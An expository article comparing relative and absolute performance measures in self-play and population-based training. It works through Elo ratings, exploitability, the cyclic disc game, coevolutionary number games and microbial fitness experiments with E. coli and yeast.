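# Relative and absolute measures of performance in self-play and population-based training

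## What a score against changing opponents measures

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it practise against current or earlier copies of itself. On the first day of training, a chess program that learns this way moves almost at random, as does its copy, and it wins half its games. By the last day both play very well, and it still wins half its games. A plot of its daily win rate would be flat, just as it would be if the program had learned nothing.

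Training changes a program's *policy*, the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. Self-play typically improves one policy, while population-based training works on many at once, copying and altering those that score best. In both, the usual score is a *relative measure*, which depends on opponents or peers that also change during training. An *absolute measure* uses a fixed standard. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for people who train agents in the Unity game engine, warns that reward may be a poor guide to progress in adversarial games because it depends entirely on how good the opponent is.

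### Why the average is always zero

Chess, Go and two-player poker are *zero-sum games*: one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Write $u(a,b)$ for what policy $a$ wins on average from policy $b$. If the game is also symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and neither seat carries an advantage, then

$$u(a,b) = -u(b,a).$$

A single game of chess isn't symmetric because White moves first, but a match in which each side plays both colours equally often is. Setting $b = a$ gives $u(a,a) = 0$, which is an even score on this scale, as with the chess program above.

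The same thing happens with a whole population. Let $x_a$ be the share of the population that uses policy $a$, and pair policies at random. The average payoff is

$$\bar u = \sum_a \sum_b x_a x_b\, u(a,b).$$

Every pair of different policies appears twice in this sum, once as $x_a x_b\, u(a,b)$ and once as $x_b x_a\, u(b,a)$, and the two terms cancel. The terms with $a = b$ are zero. So the average is zero for every population, good or bad, as *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2025) also notes.

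Suppose a population playing rock-paper-scissors is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Rock scores $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ on average, paper scores $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and scissors scores $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The average weighted by their shares is $-0.05 + 0.09 - 0.04 = 0$.

It helps to see how little this number has to do with skill. Suppose skill really is a single quantity $f$, and $u(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$, so that the better policy wins by the size of the gap. Now raise every policy's $f$ by ten. No payoff changes. Lower every $f$ by ten, and again no payoff changes. A flat average is therefore compatible with progress, stagnation and decline, and no amount of extra data on games within the population will separate them. (Mean relative fitness in biology, which equals 1 by definition, is a constant of a similar kind.)

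### Where a moving curve comes from

The identity covers only the average score of a whole population against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game. Published training curves do change, so they must come from other arrangements, four of which are common.

A learner can train against frozen or older copies of itself. These opponents lag behind, so the learner can score above half, but its score falls back when newer copies enter the pool. The score is relative because the pool changes, even though each opponent is fixed. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trains a simulated badminton player this way. For the first 3 million steps, the opponents came mostly from recent checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), and performance tended to level off near the end of that stage. Ding suspects the policy overfitted to a narrow local style, and the second stage drew most opponents from further back in the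 policy's history. A policy can improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style of play. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace this problem to self-play's assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier policies.

Another arrangement sets one role against the other, such as an attacker against a defender, or a proposer that sets tasks against a solver that attempts them. Even if the two roles' payoffs sum to zero, each role has its own score curve, which reflects changes in both roles. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9 when only the solver trained. When both roles trained, the solver's reward rose and then dipped slightly. *Search Self-play* attributes the dip to the proposer learning to set harder tasks, but the dip alone can't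 establish this because a solver that was getting worse would also produce one. Joint training also gave the highest average score in evaluation, which is better evidence for the paper's explanation.

Plots from population-based training often show one member's average score against the rest. The average over all members is always zero, but a single member can score higher, as paper did above with 0.3. A member's score can also change while the member stays the same. If the population shifts to 20% rock, 30% paper and 50% scissors, paper's average becomes $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$.

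In games that aren't zero-sum, the total payoff isn't fixed, so even the population's own average can change, and it can fall. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives jail terms for the Prisoner's Dilemma that show how. Two suspects serve 2 years each if both lie and 7 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar serves 8. Confessing saves a year whatever the other suspect does, so a population of liars who each learn to shorten their own sentence ends up as a population of confessors, and the average sentence rises from 2 years to 7.

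At the opposite extreme, both players in every pairing receive the same payoff. The average payoff then rises, at least under *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection in which each type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Suppose there are three types, and paired players get 1 each if their types differ and 0 if they match. Starting from shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the average payoff is 0.34. The rare types do better, so the shares even out and the average rises towards two thirds.

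Yin and colleagues give a reason to be careful about concluding that this population is improving and a zero-sum one isn't. They change the payoffs in this example so that type $i$ wins $x_j - x_i$ from type $j$, which means the rarer type wins by the difference in shares. The new game is zero-sum, so its average payoff is always zero, yet the shares follow exactly the same path as before. They prove that every replicator dynamics with polynomial equations has a zero-sum version like this, although the payoffs may have to depend on the current state of the population. The average can therefore rise or stay flat for the same history of shares, depending on how one writes down the payoffs.

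### Cycles and Elo ratings

The single skill number $f$ put all policies in one order, which is impossible in rock-paper-scissors. A game is *non-transitive* if it contains policies A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Balduzzi and colleagues note that such cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker. Chess, shogi and Go have a reputation for being mostly transitive, which *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) repeats, though *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess.

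Most reports of self-play nonetheless summarise strength in one number per player, the *Elo rating*, named after Arpad Elo. Ratings are fitted so that differences between them predict results. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by $d$ points, the player's expected score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A 300-point lead gives $E = 0.849$. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a page from an online course, calculates this for players rated 2600 and 2300, and Unity's manual gives the same 85% for players rated 2100 and 1800. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

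After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. With the course's settings, the 2600 player gains about 2 points by winning and loses about 14 by losing. Because the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up, the average rating in a closed pool stays constant, which is the zero-average identity in different units. A self-play rating can still climb if older copies stay in the pool, because the rating curve then shows the gap between new versions and old ones.

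An anchor can remove the arbitrary offset. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses MoHex, a program that plays the board game Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and sets its rating to zero, so each rating measures distance from perfect play. This works only as well as the Elo model fits the results, and the fit can be poor. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all three moves get the same rating, so the model predicts an even score between paper and rock, even though paper always wins.

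Ratings can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* considers three agents where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the first two results correspond to gaps of about 35 and 14 rating points, which together predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. No set of ratings can fit all three results, and the best fit depends on which other agents are in the pool. Adding near-copies of one agent can make the predictions much worse.

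### Yardsticks that stay fixed

The most direct absolute measure is a program's results against frozen opponents. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tests its program in separate matches against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, with Stockfish's search size fixed. Each opening is played twice with colours reversed, so neither side benefits from an easier start. Because Stockfish's strength stays the same throughout training, a score that rises by more than luck would explain means that the program has become better at beating Stockfish.

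If frozen opponents also take part in training, the policy may simply learn their quirks. *Held-out opponents* avoid this because they are used only for testing. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) assembled 43 bots that play rock-paper-scissors a thousand times in a row, most of them entries in old programming competitions. They trained a network to predict the throws of 30 of these bots. It predicted 69.1% of throws in games among those 30, but only 55.7% in games among bots that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so part of what the network learned carried over to new bots. The test measured prediction rather than play, but a policy that wins by predicting its opponent should face the same problem.

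Another measure scores the policy on an outside task without opponents, such as a set of questions with known answers. In a *Search Self-play* run that trained only the proposer, the reward inside the game rose while scores on two question-answering tests first fell and then partly recovered.

The third absolute measure is *exploitability*: how much the best possible opponent would win from the policy. In a symmetric zero-sum game,

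$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_b u(b, \pi).$$

Exploitability can't be negative, because the opponent could always play $\pi$ too and break even. If it is zero, no opponent can beat the policy on average. A player who always throws rock has exploitability 1. One who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% has exploitability 0.3, which is what paper earned against that mixture earlier. Throwing each a third of the time brings exploitability to zero. In games with two different roles, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) averages the best opponent's winnings over both roles.

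The difficulty is finding the best opponent. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations for five games with millions of distinct decision situations, and these run in under two minutes. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player poker variant with free bet sizes, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for an exact calculation. Researchers usually train an opponent instead. For its larger games, *NashPG* (2025) freezes the policy at each checkpoint and trains a new opponent against it. That opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on what the best opponent would win, because a better-trained one might win more.

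All of these measures are absolute in the sense that they use a fixed standard, but someone has to choose that standard, and another choice may rank the same policies differently. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from the annual computer poker competition, where the top three finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand of each other. A simple attacking method won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from every program they examined, while folding every hand would lose only 750. Act1, the program that held up best under attack, had lost its competition match to Slumbot, which lost more to the attacker. The attacks give only lower bounds, so the true order of exploitability could be different, but this uncertainty can't account for the large gap between competition results and worst-case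 results.

Lanctot and colleagues' bots show why average score against the field and loss to the worst opponent can't replace each other as measures. A bot that throws at random is almost impossible to exploit, but it gains nothing on average, even against a bot that always throws rock. PhasenBott, which switches among several fixed strategies, averages 232 points per thousand throws against the field but loses 112 to its worst opponent. Shofar averages 152 and loses at most 17. Which of these two is better depends on whether it is expected to face the whole field or its worst opponent.

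In chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish a strong player from a weak one. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that a strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, since the best opponent beats each every time. They suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

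## The disc game: a rating that rises while the player goes in a circle

Exploitability usually takes a lot of computation to measure, but in the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as an example of a purely cyclic game, it depends only on a policy's distance from the center of the disc. This makes it easy to track a policy's rating and exploitability side by side.

A policy in this game is a point in a disc, here of radius 1. Let $r_v$ be the distance of policy $v$ from the centre and $\theta_v$ its anticlockwise angle. Then $v$ wins from $w$

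$$u(v,w) = v_2 w_1 - v_1 w_2 = r_v r_w \sin(\theta_v - \theta_w).$$

(The paper gives the payoff in two forms with opposite signs; using the other one would only make everything below run clockwise.) A policy beats any opponent less than half a turn behind it. Among opponents at the same distance from the center, it wins by the most against the one exactly a quarter turn behind. Three policies spaced evenly around the rim beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

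The best opponent for $v$ is on the rim, a quarter turn ahead, and wins $r_v$, so the exploitability of $v$ is its distance from the centre. Exploitability is 0 at the centre, where the policy draws with every opponent, and 1 everywhere on the rim.

### Twelve wins in a row

In the self-play loop that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, a training routine looks for a new policy that scores better against the current one. The new policy then becomes the opponent, and the loop repeats. Nothing in the loop tests self-play's assumption that beating the last version implies beating all the earlier ones.

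Suppose the policy starts on the rim and each round moves it 30 degrees ahead. Since $\sin 30° = 0.5$, each new version has a payoff of 0.5 against the one before. If the probability of winning is (1 + payoff)/2, it wins 75% of games against its predecessor, a gap of $400 \log_{10} 3 \approx 191$ points on the Elo scale. The running total of these gaps, or *chained rating*, rises by about 2,290 points over 12 rounds. But 12 steps of 30 degrees make a full turn, so the thirteenth version is the policy that training started from.

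| Rounds | Chained rating | Win rate against predecessor | Win rate against first version | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 573 | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 1,145 | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 1,718 | 75% | 0% | 1 |
| 12 | 2,290 | 75% | 50% | 1 |

A lead of 2,290 points predicts that the thirteenth version will beat the first 531,441 times for every loss ($3^{12}$, because each step multiplies the odds by three), but they would actually split their games evenly.

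The win rate against the first version is an absolute measure, but it is still a poor guide here because it only describes play against that one opponent. Someone relying on it would conclude after three rounds that the policy had gone from even to unbeatable, and after nine that training had ruined it.

The policy can also start inside the rim. Suppose the training routine is gradient ascent, which changes the policy in whichever direction raises its payoff fastest. Against a copy of itself, that direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so a step of length $\eta r$ moves a policy at distance $r$ out to distance $r\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.577$, each step turns the policy by 30 degrees and moves it 15% further from the centre. A policy that starts at distance 0.1 reaches the rim in about 16 steps. Along the way its win rate against its predecessor rises from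 50.3% towards 75%, while its exploitability grows tenfold, so it gets worse by the fixed standard.

### Fitting all the results at once

The chained rating uses only games between neighbours. We could instead have all twelve distinct versions play each other and fit one set of ratings to all the results.

The usual method picks the ratings that make the observed results most probable. At the best fit, each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Each version here plays eleven opponents. It beats the five behind it, loses to the five ahead by matching amounts, and draws with the one opposite, so it scores exactly 5.5 out of 11. Equal ratings predict 5.5 for everyone, and the best fit is unique apart from a constant added to all ratings. The jointly fitted ratings are therefore all the same, and the 2,290 points disappear. (Including the thirteenth version would tilt the fit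 by up to about 27 points either way, because the first version's style would then count twice.)

This only works because the twelve versions cover the whole circle. After three rounds there are four versions, and the newest beats the others by 0.5, 0.87 and 1, so any sensible rating would rank it first. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock and paper, where paper looks better unless scissors is also present. A policy that seems to dominate may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet seen in full.

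Tests of worst-case performance have the same problem. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) estimate worst-case performance with a finite set of opponents and argue that the set has to be strategically diverse. In the disc game, for example, the fourth version's worst result against its three predecessors is a win by 0.5, but a policy a quarter turn further on would beat it by 1.

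Keeping a longer record helps if the record covers the whole cycle. *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, by Bader-Natal and Pollack, describes a method that keeps whole past populations in memory and compares the newest with the oldest, scoring both against every opponent population in memory. Applied to the disc game with a memory of only four versions, this comparison would show progress forever, because the newest of any four consecutive versions beats the other three. With all twelve in memory, the newest and the oldest both average zero. In a real game, however, nobody knows the length of the cycle in advance.

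### When the policy also gets worse

The disc game is an extreme case, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that few games are purely cyclic or purely transitive. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of the kind they consider is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. So a natural next step is to give each policy on the rim a skill $s$ and let the winning margin be

$$m(a,b) = s_a - s_b + \sin(\theta_a - \theta_b).$$

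Now let each round move the policy 30 degrees ahead as before, but also cost it 0.05 of skill. Every version still beats the last, by $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$, so self-play accepts every step. After 12 rounds the angles match again and only the lost skill remains, so the thirteenth version loses to the first by 0.60. Adding up the margins between neighbours shows where the error comes from:

$$12 \times 0.45 = \underbrace{-0.60}_{\text{change in skill}} + \underbrace{6.00}_{\text{twelve cyclic gains}} = 5.40.$$

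The cyclic gains are unrelated to how good the policy is, and they are ten times as large as the real change. Exploitability also gets worse, rising from 1 to 1.60 if the best opponent can be no more skilled than the first version.

A joint fit does much better here. When we average each version's margins over the full circle, the cyclic sine terms cancel, leaving only the version's skill relative to the average, which falls by 0.05 each round. So two ratings computed from the same versions can move in opposite directions, depending on which pairs played.

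In a purely transitive game, the chained rating is right. If $u(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$, the gains between neighbours add up to $f(v_{13}) - f(v_1)$ because the intermediate terms cancel. If Elo's model holds exactly, rating gaps add up in the same way, and a 75% win rate at each of the twelve steps would make the last version a 531,441-to-1 favourite over the first. Garnelo and colleagues prove that in any game where the outcome depends only on a difference in skill, a small gradient step that improves a policy against one opponent doesn't make it worse against any other. In the disc game, improving against one opponent can make a policy worse against another. Moving a rim policy 30 degrees ahead raises its payoff against its old self from 0 to 0.5, but lowers its payoff against a rim policy that was a quarter turn behind from 1 to 0.87.

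So the chained rating is as trustworthy as the assumption that the cyclic part is small. Go programs offer some evidence about how small it is in real board games.

### What can rise without limit

A chained rating is a sum, so it has no upper limit. Each trip around the disc adds 2,290 points, so ten trips add 22,900, even though they cycle through the same twelve policies. A rising rating is therefore not evidence that training keeps producing new policies.

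A win rate can't keep rising indefinitely because it stops at 100%. In the disc game, it climbs from 50% to 75% during each round and falls back to 50% when a newer copy becomes the opponent. Over twelve rounds, this pattern repeats twelve times, and few readers would mistake it for steady progress. The chained rating is calculated from the same results, but it includes the climbs and leaves out the resets, so it keeps rising.

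There is still a good reason to replace the opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, if Elo's model holds, a learner that is much stronger than a fixed opponent stops learning from it. With a 1,000-point lead, the learner already wins 99.7% of the time, and another 100 points would raise that only to 99.8%. Self-play keeps the opponent close in rating, so the training signal stays strong.

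The same problem may also occur outside the disc game. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each spread 10 coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. They compared self-play with three methods that keep a growing population and train new policies against mixtures of its members. The final policy from self-play did worst, but the population of all the policies self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of the three other methods. This suggests that self-play had found useful strategies and that its final policy had lost some of them, although part of the difference must come from the fact that a mixture can be stronger than any of its members, which matters a great deal in poker. In a second resource-allocation game, self-play did worst whether judged by its final policy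 or by its whole population.

### The number games

A relative score can also mislead for reasons other than cycles. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) distinguish a player's perceived performance, which is its score against current opponents, from its performance on an external metric. They built three very simple games in which both can be computed, and found that a gap between the two, together with multidimensional strategies, can be enough to cause oscillation and failure.

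In the simplest game a policy is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the larger number wins. The program stores each number as a string of 100 bits and counts the ones. The external metric is the number itself. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, writes the perceived score of $x$ against a sample of opponents $y_1, \dots, y_\mu$ as the share it beats:

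$$f_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\#\{\,i : x > y_i\,\}.$$

There is no cycle anywhere in this game. Selection on the number itself would solve it easily.

Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes two populations of 25 that evolved against each other. When each member faced 15 opponents from the other population, both populations reached the maximum, so the relative score worked as a training signal. With only one opponent per member, the populations periodically disengaged and stopped improving.

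This loss of contact is called *disengagement*. It happens when one population gets so far ahead that its members win every contest. Suppose all the opponents have more than 90 ones. A member with 80 ones and a member with 30 ones both score zero, so both are equally likely to be selected. The same is true of the winners, who all have perfect records. A small sample of opponents makes this more likely, because two members of different quality may get the same score just from the opponents they drew.

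Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, studied disengagement by giving one population an advantage. Each member faced five opponents, and each bit had a 3% chance of mutating per generation. Mutated bits became ones half the time in the ordinary population and three quarters of the time in the favoured one. In a typical run, both populations started from zero and came close to the maximum between generations 100 and 150. They then disengaged for about 25 generations, re-engaged, and disengaged again from generation 250 to 500.

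During these periods, mutation alone determines how the populations change. If a share $p$ of the bits are ones and a mutated bit becomes a one with probability $B$, then $p$ changes by $0.03(B-p)$ per generation on average. The distance to $B$ halves about every 23 generations, so the favoured population drifts towards 75 ones and the other towards 50. The favoured population wins nearly all its games during this drift, so a chart of its wins would show it at its peak while its number of ones is falling.

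Contact returned only when mutation happened to bring the two populations close enough for an unexpected win. With a stronger advantage, where 90% of the favoured population's mutated bits became ones, contact broke within 50 generations and didn't return during the run.

Cartlidge's remedy was to stop rewarding perfect records. Let $x$ be a member's number of wins divided by the best record in its population. The favoured population then received the reward

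$$\frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which peaks at $x = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a member with three quarters as many wins as the leader gets a reward of 1, while the leader gets 0.89. In the runs that used this reward from the start, the populations stayed in contact throughout, even with the stronger advantage. Switching to it after contact had broken did nothing.

Rewarding wins less led to worse results when Cartlidge ran a version with a single population playing against itself, which can't disengage in this way. Over 30 runs per setting, the average number of ones at generation 600 was 99.1 with $\lambda = 1$, 94.8 with $\lambda = 0.75$ and 75.1 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Full reward for winning is best when the opponents are sure to stay evenly matched, which isn't guaranteed with two separate populations.

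Drawing opponents from the whole range of numbers could also avoid disengagement. Richter notes that the perceived score approaches the external one if the sample is large and spread evenly over the scale. Cartlidge tried evenly spread random opponents, though not in large samples, and the population hovered around 60 ones, compared with the 50 that mutation alone would give. It did much better against an evolving population that stayed engaged. Most random opponents are so weak or so strong that every member of the population gets the same result against them.

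The other two games give each player ten numbers, and the best possible player has a ten in every position. In one of these games, the winner is the player who leads in the position where the two differ most. Noble reports that players specialised in a few positions at a time and that no true generalists evolved. An example with three numbers shows how this can happen. (7, 2, 2) beats (4, 4, 4) because its lead of 3 in the first position is larger than its deficit of 2 in each of the others. (5, 5, 0) then beats (7, 2, 2) with a lead of 3 in the second position. The totals fall from 12 to 11 to 10, even though each new player beats the one before it. This rule does allow cycles, since (4, 4, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), so the one-number game is a clearer example of failure without a cycle.

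In the last game, the player with the higher number in the position where the two are closest wins. With two numbers, (1, 0) beats (0, 10), because the players differ by only 1 in the first position and by 10 in the second. A player can therefore win by giving up nearly everything it was good at. Noble reports that the external score sometimes fell under this rule, and that selection rather than random drift caused the fall. Unlike a policy on the rim of the disc, however, a player with tens in every position can never lose, and it also has the highest external score. The populations whose scores fell were therefore moving away from an unbeatable policy.

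## Yeast and bacteria: mean relative fitness in the laboratory

Microbiologists can freeze samples of a population as it evolves, thaw them years later and make them compete with their descendants. The thawed ancestors work like saved checkpoints in self-play. Nobody can read a living cell's quality directly, the way a programmer can read a player's quality from its numbers in the number games.

### Absolute and relative fitness

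The *absolute fitness* of a type, $W_i$, is the number of surviving offspring that an individual of that type leaves on average in one generation. Its *relative fitness* is this number divided by the population's mean, $w_i = W_i/\bar W$. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, then the mean relative fitness is

$$\sum_i p_i w_i = \frac{\sum_i p_i W_i}{\bar W} = 1.$$

This is true of a population that doubles every day and of one that is dying out. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, list two resulting limitations. Relative fitness can't be compared across populations, and a model that uses only relative fitness needs the population's size to be set separately, so the population never shrinks however badly its members do.

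Relative fitness does determine how the shares change. In the next generation, type $i$ has a share of $p_i w_i$, so it spreads if its relative fitness is above 1. This is the replicator dynamics in discrete generations. In continuous time, with $f_i$ for the growth rate of type $i$, the same rule becomes

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Laboratory papers also use "relative fitness" to mean growth compared with one chosen reference strain. If the reference is a frozen ancestor, this is an absolute measure, and "fitness against the ancestor" is a less confusing name for it.

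### Fisher's theorem and a strain that is 70% fitter

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. As Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, restates it, the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness (the variance that remains if each gene contributes a fixed amount). For types that reproduce without sex and have fixed absolute fitnesses, this takes one line:

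$$\Delta \bar W = \sum_i p_i \frac{W_i}{\bar W}\, W_i - \bar W = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(W)}{\bar W}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so selection can't lower the mean here.

Populations don't necessarily grow faster and faster as they evolve. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that if they always did, sharks and ginkgoes would have had very sluggish population growth in the Triassic, which nobody believes. Her explanation starts with a competition between an ancestral strain and a descendant that is 70% fitter, with a million individuals of each. The ancestor might double to 2 million while the descendant reaches 3.4 million, or the ancestor might stay at 1 million while the descendant reaches 1.7 million. If there is room for only 2 million individuals in total, the ancestor falls to 740,740 and the descendant rises to 1,259,260. The descendant's share goes from 50% to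 63% in all three cases, so the shares alone aren't enough to determine which one happened.

In the second case, mean fitness starts at 1.35 with a variance of 0.1225, and it rises by $0.1225/1.35 \approx 0.09$, as the formula predicts. In the third case, mean fitness stays at 1 because the number of individuals never changes. The following table gives each type's fitness in the third case as the descendant takes over.

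| Descendant's share | Descendant's fitness | Ancestor's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | 1 |

The descendant is 70% fitter than the ancestor in every row where both are present, but its fitness falls as descendants become more common. If the two start in equal numbers, we would expect less than one ancestor to remain after 28 rounds. From then on, each descendant only replaces itself, so a biologist who started measuring then would find a mean fitness of 1, not 1.7.

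Kokko takes the general version of this argument from a 1992 paper by Frank and Slatkin. Let $E$ be the environment when the competitors are ancestors and $E'$ the environment when they are descendants, and write $\bar W'|E$ for the mean fitness of descendants in the ancestors' environment. Then

$$\bar W'|E' - \bar W|E = \underbrace{\left(\bar W'|E - \bar W|E\right)}_{\text{gain in the old environment}} + \underbrace{\left(\bar W'|E' - \bar W'|E\right)}_{\text{loss as competitors improve}}.$$

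For the 70% fitter strain in a population of constant size, this equation becomes $0 = 0.7 - 0.7$. The first term is positive by Fisher's theorem, which doesn't determine the second. Fisher called the second term a deterioration of the environment, which is a confusing name because the temperature and food supply may be unchanged, with conditions worse for an individual only because its rivals are better.

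Grafen similarly breaks down the yearly change in mean fitness for sexual populations of constant size. Selection's contribution is positive every year, and the remaining changes cancel it exactly.

The two terms don't have to cancel. In Kokko's example of a net loss, each tree in a forest uses energy to grow a trunk so that it can outshade its neighbours. The forest as a whole gets no more light than a low mat of plants would, and probably turns that light into seeds more slowly. Farmers have reversed some of this loss and raised yields by breeding shorter crops.

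### Bacteria and their frozen ancestor

The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single strain. As *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium every day and store samples every 500 generations. Each population regrows on a small amount of glucose, going through about 6.6 generations a day.

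To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved sample with a reference strain. A genetic marker with no effect on growth makes one competitor form red colonies and the other white ones, so they can count both before and after the competition. They then divide the evolved population's growth rate by that of the reference. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give a curve fitted to competitions against the ancestor over the first 50,000 generations:

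$$w(t) = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

This gives about 1.66 at generation 40,000 and, by extrapolation, 1.72 at generation 60,000. Over the same period, the mean relative fitness within each population was 1 every day.

(This figure of about 70% is a ratio of growth rates, so it isn't the same quantity as Kokko's 70%, which compares how many copies each strain leaves. If an equal mixture grows 100-fold in a day and one strain grows 1.7 times as fast, the slower strain multiplies about 21-fold and the faster one about 179-fold.)

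After that one day, the ancestor makes up only 11% of the cells. Wiser and Lenski (2015) note in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* that the weaker competitor becomes too rare to count precisely as the fitness gap widens. Measuring against a fixed opponent in self-play also becomes imprecise once the learner wins nearly every game.

Lenski and colleagues therefore replaced the ancestor with a stronger fixed opponent, a clone from generation 40,000, and ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, because the other three no longer suited the standard test. All nine had higher estimated fitness at generation 50,000 than at 40,000, and higher again at 60,000. The average gain over the 20,000 generations was 5.1%. The curve above predicted 3.9%, and a rival curve with an upper limit on fitness predicted only 1.3%.

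Switching opponents carries the same risk as in the disc game, that gains against successive opponents don't add up. To check for this, Lenski and colleagues used the older measurements against the ancestor to predict how each of the nine populations would do against the new opponent. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.82. An earlier study by de Visser and Lenski, with hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population, had also found no significant departures from transitivity. So the rise in fitness against the ancestor looks like real progress at living in these flasks.

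Kokko quotes a 2010 review by Lenski, which reports that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when the two grow separately rather than in competition. The evolved cells are also larger. She uses this to correct an online encyclopedia, which stated in 2021 that the evolved populations grew about 70% faster than the ancestral strain.

A strain that outcompetes its ancestor doesn't necessarily do better alone. It could grow faster than its ancestor and still stop at a lower cell count. In a shared flask, a cell that takes up glucose quickly leaves less for its rivals, but no individual cell gains an advantage from a higher final count. Whether the strain has improved by a fixed standard therefore depends on whether that standard is success in competition with the ancestor or the final number of cells it produces alone.

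### A yeast lineage that loses to its ancestor

*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) describes an experiment in which about 600 populations of baker's yeast evolved for 1,000 generations. In a lineage from one population, the fitness gains did not add up, and a cell line from the end of the experiment surprised the researchers by losing to the ancestor in direct competition.

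They thawed samples from three points and isolated an Early clone (generation 0), an Intermediate clone (generation 335) and a Late clone (generation 1,000). They then mixed the clones in pairs at various starting ratios and followed each mixture for 50 generations.

| Competition | Advantage of the later clone |
|---|---|
| Intermediate against Early | 3.8% |
| Late against Intermediate | 1.2% |
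| Late against Early, if the gains add up | 5.0% |
| Late against Early, measured | depends on the starting ratio, often negative |
| Late against Early without its virus | 4.3% at every starting ratio |

With a 3.8% advantage per generation, Intermediate would grow from half of a mixture to about 87% of it in 50 generations.

The explanation is a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. It carries instructions for a toxin and for immunity to that toxin. Early cells have both, so they kill any neighbour that lacks immunity. The Intermediate clone no longer makes the toxin but is still immune. The Late clone has lost the immunity too, so Early cells poison it, but it can safely compete with Intermediate cells.

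This also explains why the starting ratio matters. The Late clone loses when Early cells are common because there is a lot of toxin, but it wins if it starts out common enough that there is too little toxin to stop it. Whichever type starts above the threshold tends to take over, so a single Late cell among Early cells would be at its greatest disadvantage.

To test the explanation, Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the Early clone and repeated the competition. The Late clone won by 4.3% at every starting ratio, fairly close to the 5.0% expected from adding up the two steps, so its own genes had improved. In the disc game, by contrast, all twelve gains came from the cycle and there was no underlying improvement.

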